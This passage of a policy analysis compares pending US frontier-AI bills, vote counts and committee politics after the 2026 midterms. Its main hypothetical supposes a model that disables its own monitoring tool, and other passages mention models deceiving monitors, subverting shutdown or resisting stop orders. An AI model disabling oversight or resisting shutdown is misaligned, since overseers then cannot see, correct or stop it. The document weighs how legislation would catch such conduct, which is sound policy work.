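Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. If this secondhand account is right, one company's objections helped delay the Senate's most promising bill.

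In mid-October, Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had quietly shown lawmakers the company's own draft bill. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above roughly the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic's draft therefore explicitly covers loss of control, which Cruz's description does not.

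Developers would have to test their models and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

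Anthropic would gain a great deal from the draft. In June it had to turn off its newest models for nearly three weeks because of a letter from the Commerce Department, and no judge had reviewed the evidence. Under the draft, officials would have to persuade a judge before taking a model offline, and they would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. A method for bypassing a model's safeguards might not be enough to show that.

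Having to go to court could delay the government's response in an emergency. Judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, so a well-prepared Commerce Department might not lose much time. But it would first have to gather evidence that a judge without technical training could follow, and officials often know least at the start of an emergency. The FRONTIER Act creates the opposite risk, because it would let the Secretary keep a model offline for up to 45 days before most legal challenges could begin.

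Anthropic's proposal may cover some companies that the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves alone. The company based its draft on its June framework, which applies to developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework would therefore cover a laboratory that builds such models and spends that much on research but has no customers, while the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would not.

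The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so it presumably considers its own draft strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

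### Democratic seats and the votes required

The election on November 3 changed who would have to agree to any of these bills. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported the Senate result that night. The next morning, Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) put Democrats at 54 Senate seats, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. By December 1, Lau and colleagues counted 56 Democratic seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, with three House seats not included.

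| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats from January | 56 | At least 259 |
| Votes needed to end debate | 60 | Not applicable |
| Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | 4 | None |
| Votes needed to override a veto, with every member voting | 67 | 290 |
| Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | 11 | 28 to 31 |

Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting. When Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defense bill on January 1, 2021, the Senate voted 81 to 13, so 63 votes would have been enough.

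Thune and Cruz were negotiating a safety bill, and Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have sponsored others. These four Republicans would bring the total to exactly 60, but they want different laws. Hawley wants mandatory federal testing, whereas Kennedy wants companies to control their own kill switches. Cruz wants to override state laws, which would lose Democratic votes. A narrower bill would win votes more easily. For example, three Republican senators introduced the whistleblower bill with three Democrats.

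A Senate majority could also change the rule on ending debate if nearly all Democrats agreed, but not the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto, which the Constitution requires.

Overriding a veto would require votes from a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and roughly a sixth of the House's. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus had eight Republican members at its launch. Even if all eight return in January and vote to override, supporters would need at least 20 more House Republicans.

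### What the exit poll asked about

In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. This is probably the NBC poll that Lau and colleagues reported, in which more than half of voters said the two issues weighed heavily on their choice.

The wording combines AI with data centers, so a voter angry about a new data center's effect on electricity bills would count even if she had never heard of loss of control. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so local concerns probably explain much of the result. Lawmakers cannot tell from the figure how many voters wanted a kill switch or independent audits.

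An AP-NORC poll in September was more direct, with 64% of Americans saying AI was developing "too fast", AP reported. That supports taking some action, but not any particular bill. The poll may also matter less to the Republicans whose votes an override needs. Many of those still in office after a bad year for their party probably hold safe seats, where they have more to fear from a primary challenge than from the general public.

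### Trump and the veto

On September 14, during the Senate talks, Trump said the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

After the election he posted a photograph of a red cap with "VETO" on it. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," he told the New York Times, according to Boston 25 News. But he added that he was "certainly open to working" if Democrats had some good ideas. He was talking about Congress in general, so the remark is not evidence of a new position on AI.

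Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these goals involves control of frontier models, but the president might accept some safety rules in a bill that also advanced several of his priorities. He would probably want the bill to override state laws, as the White House also asked in March. Daniels doubted that Democrats could easily make such a deal and still convince their voters that it met all their concerns.

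The Senate talks had already stalled when Trump and six companies signed the voluntary accord on September 29, but the accord gives Republicans another reason to wait. A senator who does not want to cross Trump can say that the companies have promised to monitor their models and hire auditors, and that Congress should see how this works first. That argument is temporary, because the companies set themselves deadlines of December 31 and January 31. If one of them misses a deadline or publishes nothing useful, supporters of a law will have a good example of why promises are not enough.

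Solender observed that Congress most often works across party lines after a crisis, and pointed to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. But President Biden wanted to sign those laws. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, guessed that only an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach would change Trump's mind or produce two-thirds majorities. He urged people to draft good legislation now, because lawmakers in a panic might use whatever text was available. His advice seems right, since several current bills have gaps that their sponsors would have little time to fix during an emergency.

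### The defense bill

An AI measure in the fiscal 2027 NDAA could become law even if the president were reluctant to sign it, because he would have to reject the whole defense budget to stop it. The Senate's version contains limits on AI in weapons, but in early December it was unclear whether negotiators had kept them.

Most of the recent effort has gone into restricting chip exports. Members of both parties pushed for tighter controls in the final bill because of questions about how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China and how the administration had handled the company. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

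These restrictions would not require an American developer to test, monitor or stop anything. But Wiblin thinks tighter controls would strengthen the United States' position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. The chip provisions are unlikely to help the kill switch or the FRONTIER Act pass, because adding a disputed regulatory bill could put the more popular chip measures at risk.

### Spending bills

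Government funding runs out on December 11, so Congress must pass a spending bill. Wiblin suggests using it to pay for a larger CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center. This would help officials examine models without creating new duties for companies, so Trump would have less reason to object. So far the idea seems to come only from outside Congress.

A spending bill is much less suitable for the duties themselves. The rules of both chambers discourage members from writing general laws into appropriations bills, though Congress often makes exceptions. Democrats could also try budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. They might be able to fund a testing program that way, but an audit requirement for developers would probably not qualify, because the Senate's rules limit reconciliation to measures that mainly affect the budget. Trump could veto either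 kind of bill.

### A vote before January

Few people now expect a frontier AI law in the lame-duck session. In mid-September, Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing one would be impossible before the midterms and likely impossible during the lame duck. Cruz had raised the possibility of a lame-duck markup, but in November he spoke about finding common ground in the next Congress.

Democrats have little reason to hurry. To reach 60 votes, they would need about a dozen Republicans in the outgoing Senate but four in the new Senate in January, and Johnson still controls the House schedule.

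Trump could also block a bill that reached him after about December 22 by not signing it. The president has ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays. If Congress adjourns for good before the ten days are over, an unsigned bill fails, and Congress gets no chance to override him.

### A select or joint committee

Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants a select committee on AI so that one panel can handle a subject now split among many. He proposed it in letters to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats, and withheld his endorsement from both. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with the House, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

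The candidate who most strongly supported the idea lost when Democrats reelected Schumer on December 1. Schumer has not said whether he supports it. His spokeswoman said in November that he was planning an AI agenda with the incoming heads of committees, which suggests he may leave the work to them.

Those committee heads have shown little enthusiasm. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics", and Sanders, the likely chair of the health and labor committee, did not endorse the plan. Cruz said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

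Solender reported in September that Ted Lieu had privately pitched a bipartisan select committee to House Democratic leaders. In October, Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined to rule one out. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own authority. By December 4, the Senate had not decided either.

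The chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their power, but they also have a reasonable argument. Unless the chamber gives a select committee the authority to send bills to the floor, the committee would mostly hold hearings and write reports. Schumer already led a bipartisan working group, which in 2024 recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years. Hickenlooper himself said of the period since that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything."

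If no new panel is created, who chairs the existing committees will matter more. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is the natural successor to Cruz as chair. Crowell & Moring describes her framework as requiring developers to promptly report loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. A bill based on that framework would treat loss of control as a central concern.

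More than 50 advocacy groups wrote to Schumer and Jeffries two days after the election, asking them to keep allies of the technology industry from chairing the relevant committees. According to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, the groups wanted chairs who would support binding rules, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's political action committees. The demand to protect state laws could make it harder for a chair to strike the kind of bargain Cruz wanted.

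The new chairs will be able to investigate without waiting for a law. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats gain the power to subpoena companies when Congress convenes on January 3. Trump cannot veto a subpoena. Wiblin suggests asking executives under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests. The answers could help lawmakers write a better bill and might persuade a few more Republicans that they need one.

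## How the bills would treat the same incident

The committee chairs who take over in January could advance one of the pending bills or combine several. To do either well, they would need to know which incidents each bill covers. The hypothetical case below has two versions.

A developer has $6 billion in yearly revenue and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, using $150 million of computing power. In version A, the model is unreleased and only the company's own staff use it. During ordinary coding work, it disables a tool that monitors it but harms nobody. In version B, the model has been on sale for two years and earned $700 million last year. It unintentionally causes $150 million of damage to businesses that use it by deleting records while carrying out tasks they gave it.

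The table shows how each bill would apply if it had become law unchanged and the agencies had finished their rules. The answers for the Sanders–Casar ban are based on the sponsors' summaries and press reports, which are less exact than a statute.

| | S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill) | H.R. 9917 (AI Kill Switch Act) | H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER Act) | S. 5493 (Sanders–Casar ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
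| Does it cover the developer? (A) | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover the developer? (B) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover the event? (A) | Yes, but only as something to test for | Only if it covers the developer | Possibly | Possibly |
| Does it cover the event? (B) | Perhaps, but only as something to test for | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Who must the developer tell, and when? (A) | Nobody | Probably nobody | Under Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours, if the event counts | No reporting rule described |
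| Who must the developer tell, and when? (B) | Nobody | Secretary of Homeland Security, within 15 days | Nobody, unless the developer lost control | No reporting rule described |
| Who can order a stop? (A) | Nobody | Probably nobody | Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophe is imminent | Perhaps the new AI department, if the ban covers the model |
| Who can order a stop? (B) | Nobody | Secretary of Homeland Security | Same as A | Same as A |
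| What does refusal cost? | At least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in testing | Up to $2 million a day for not reporting, $20 million for defying an order | Up to $1 million a day for not reporting, $10 million and possible prison for defying an order | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

### Version A

The AI Kill Switch Act pending in the U.S. House of Representatives probably would not cover version A, because the revenue the bill requires must come from "such technology" and an unreleased model has no customers. The bill's examples of lost control do, however, include a system "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism".

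This reading is uncertain because a company this size probably sells other large models, and one of those might bring the company under the bill. The bill's duties would then apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could mean any large model the company owns. If so, the company would have 15 days to report version A, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to stop using the model.

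The FRONTIER Act before the House of Representatives clearly covers the developer, because it applies to anyone who trains a large enough model, but it is less clear whether the company must report the event. One kind of reportable incident is a model "using deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The model used deception if it made the tool send false reports that all was well, but probably not if it typed a command to turn the tool off and the command appeared in the activity log. The company would also have to judge whether the event revealed a greater risk of catastrophe, and it would have an interest in deciding that it didn't.

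The company might have to report version A as a "loss of control" instead, but the bill doesn't define that term, and it can reasonably be read in more than one way. An engineer could argue that the company lost control when it could no longer see what the model was doing. The company's lawyer could reply that the staff could still switch the model off.

A licensed verifier might report the event even if the company didn't, but this developer would need a verifier only if it had also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

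The Commerce Secretary could restrict the model's internal use only after at least a preliminary determination that a catastrophic risk was imminent. One disabled tool probably wouldn't justify that. Tests showing that the same model could break into hospital networks would make the case much stronger.

Version A easily fits the definitions in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. As introduced, the bill counts a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" as a loss-of-control scenario. But that definition only guides the Energy Department's testers, and the company would not have to report the event.

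Under the Sanders–Casar bill, version A might be a sign that the model is illegal. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said the ban would reach systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Turning off a monitor is not quite the same as subverting a shutdown command, but according to press reports, the introduced bill also counts the ability to deceive humans. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. A developer could therefore face prison over a model whose behavior it might not have to report under the FRONTIER Act.

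### Version B

The AI Kill Switch Act is much better suited to version B. The model's $700 million in revenue meets the bill's threshold, and the bill covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

Whether the bill applies could still depend on which year's "prevailing market price" officials used for computing power. If prices had fallen by a third since the company trained the model, training it would cost exactly $100 million at current prices and the bill would not apply, even though the model would be just as capable of deleting records.

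The reporting deadline is also uncertain. Suppose 300 customers each lost $500,000. The company might hear about the losses one at a time and not know that they had reached $100 million until it heard from the 200th customer. The bill doesn't require it to ask the customers it hasn't heard from. A company could also argue that 300 separate losses are not one incident. Lieu and Moran could address both problems by amending the bill to count losses with the same cause together and to start the 15 days when the company has reason to expect that the total will reach $100 million.

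The damage is far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than $1 billion. Even if it were $1.5 billion, the event would probably not count as a catastrophe, because an agent that deletes records by mistake, using access its customer gave it, has probably not carried out a cyberattack, evaded control or done anything else on the bill's list. If the agent kept deleting records after people told it to stop, the company might have to report a loss of control, which has no damage threshold.

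The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's tests might have revealed the fault before the model went on sale, but could not have kept the model off the market. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop the company from retraining the model to fix the fault.

The model earns about $1.9 million a day, so the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day could cost the company less than taking the model off the market. The two House bills' maximum fines for defying an emergency order are well above the model's daily revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million would exceed the whole company's revenue of about $16 million a day.

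### Why the answers differ

Lieu and Moran wrote their bill mainly for widely used products, so its coverage depends on sales. This spares companies with little AI revenue, but it makes the bill hard to apply to dangers a model poses inside the company. Obernolte and Trahan based coverage on training, so their bill applies even to models that nobody has bought. They limited most of its other provisions to catastrophic risks, which keeps the Commerce Department from having to deal with every expensive software failure.

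Version A matters more for human control, even though it harmed nobody. A model that turns off its own monitoring could do other things without anyone noticing. Version B may have little to do with control. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although no AI system had disobeyed anyone. A shutdown power that depends on the amount of damage could apply to similar accidents.

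Damage is still a useful trigger because officials can check losses against customers' records, whereas version A requires them to judge what a model was doing and how much danger it revealed. A company would also find it harder to dismiss $150 million in losses as harmless. The best law would probably use both triggers, requiring reports of warning signs and allowing stronger powers once there was evidence of serious danger.

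### What a combination would fix

If Congress passed both House bills, Homeland Security would learn about version B and Commerce might learn about version A. The company would have to deal with two departments and two deadlines, but covering both kinds of incident is worth that small burden. The departments would also need to share what they learned. But the FRONTIER Act lets only people with a "specific need to know" see incident reports, and neither bill requires Commerce to forward them to Homeland Security.

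The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would conflict, because the FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the "exclusive means" of restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could override this only if it "expressly refers to this section", and the AI Kill Switch Act does not.

Homeland Security could therefore stop the model in version B because of the damage it had already done. But if the same model resisted shutdown and seemed about to cut off power to a city's hospitals, the company could argue that only Commerce had the authority to stop it. This would make the kill switch power least certain in the most serious emergency. Commerce could still act, and a court might prioritize whichever law Congress passed later. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a cross-reference to the AI Kill Switch Act.

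Adding the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give federal testers a chance to find the behavior in version A before the model went on sale. This would work best if Commerce had to tell the Energy Department about incidents involving unreleased models. Otherwise, the testers might not know that the model had already disabled a monitoring tool.

Moran's separate incident reporting bill would fill another gap by requiring the company to report version A even if the model had not deceived anyone, as long as Commerce had designated the model.

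The Sanders–Casar ban would be much harder to combine with the others. Homeland Security might order the company to disable the ability that caused the damage in version B. If the company could do that only by retraining the model, the ban would forbid it to comply. The company might then have to shut the model down when a repair would have been enough.

### What would remain uncovered

Even under all four bills in the table, the company might not have to report version A if the model turned off the tool openly and showed no greater risk of catastrophe. If the FRONTIER Act used the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control, the company would have to report either form of version A within 72 hours.

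Officials would still lack a moderate response. Unless they thought a catastrophe was imminent, they probably could not order the company to repair the monitoring tool before using the model again. Such an order would be a small burden on the company and much easier to justify than a shutdown. It would also give officials a useful way to act on an early report.

The two House bills could also miss a model that moved from version A to version B. Suppose the company released the model in June and it caused the $150 million in damage in September. The model would have earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so the AI Kill Switch Act would not apply on the narrow reading, and the damage would still be too small for the FRONTIER Act. Nobody would then have to report the damage to the government, even though the model had already shown that it could disable its own monitoring.

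Better algorithms would create a larger gap. If a rival built an equally capable model with a quarter of the computing power, it would use 7.5 × 10^25 operations and spend $37.5 million. That is below the thresholds in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and both House bills. Only the Sanders–Casar bill would cover the rival's model, because its threshold is 10^25 operations. The other sponsors could let officials add a model when tests showed it was as capable as those already covered.

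The customers in version B would also have to recover their losses under their contracts or existing law. The fines in the first three bills would not compensate them, and the sponsors' summary of the fourth does not mention compensation. Hawley and Durbin's product-liability bill might help the customers sue, but only after the damage, and it would do nothing about version A, where nobody lost money.
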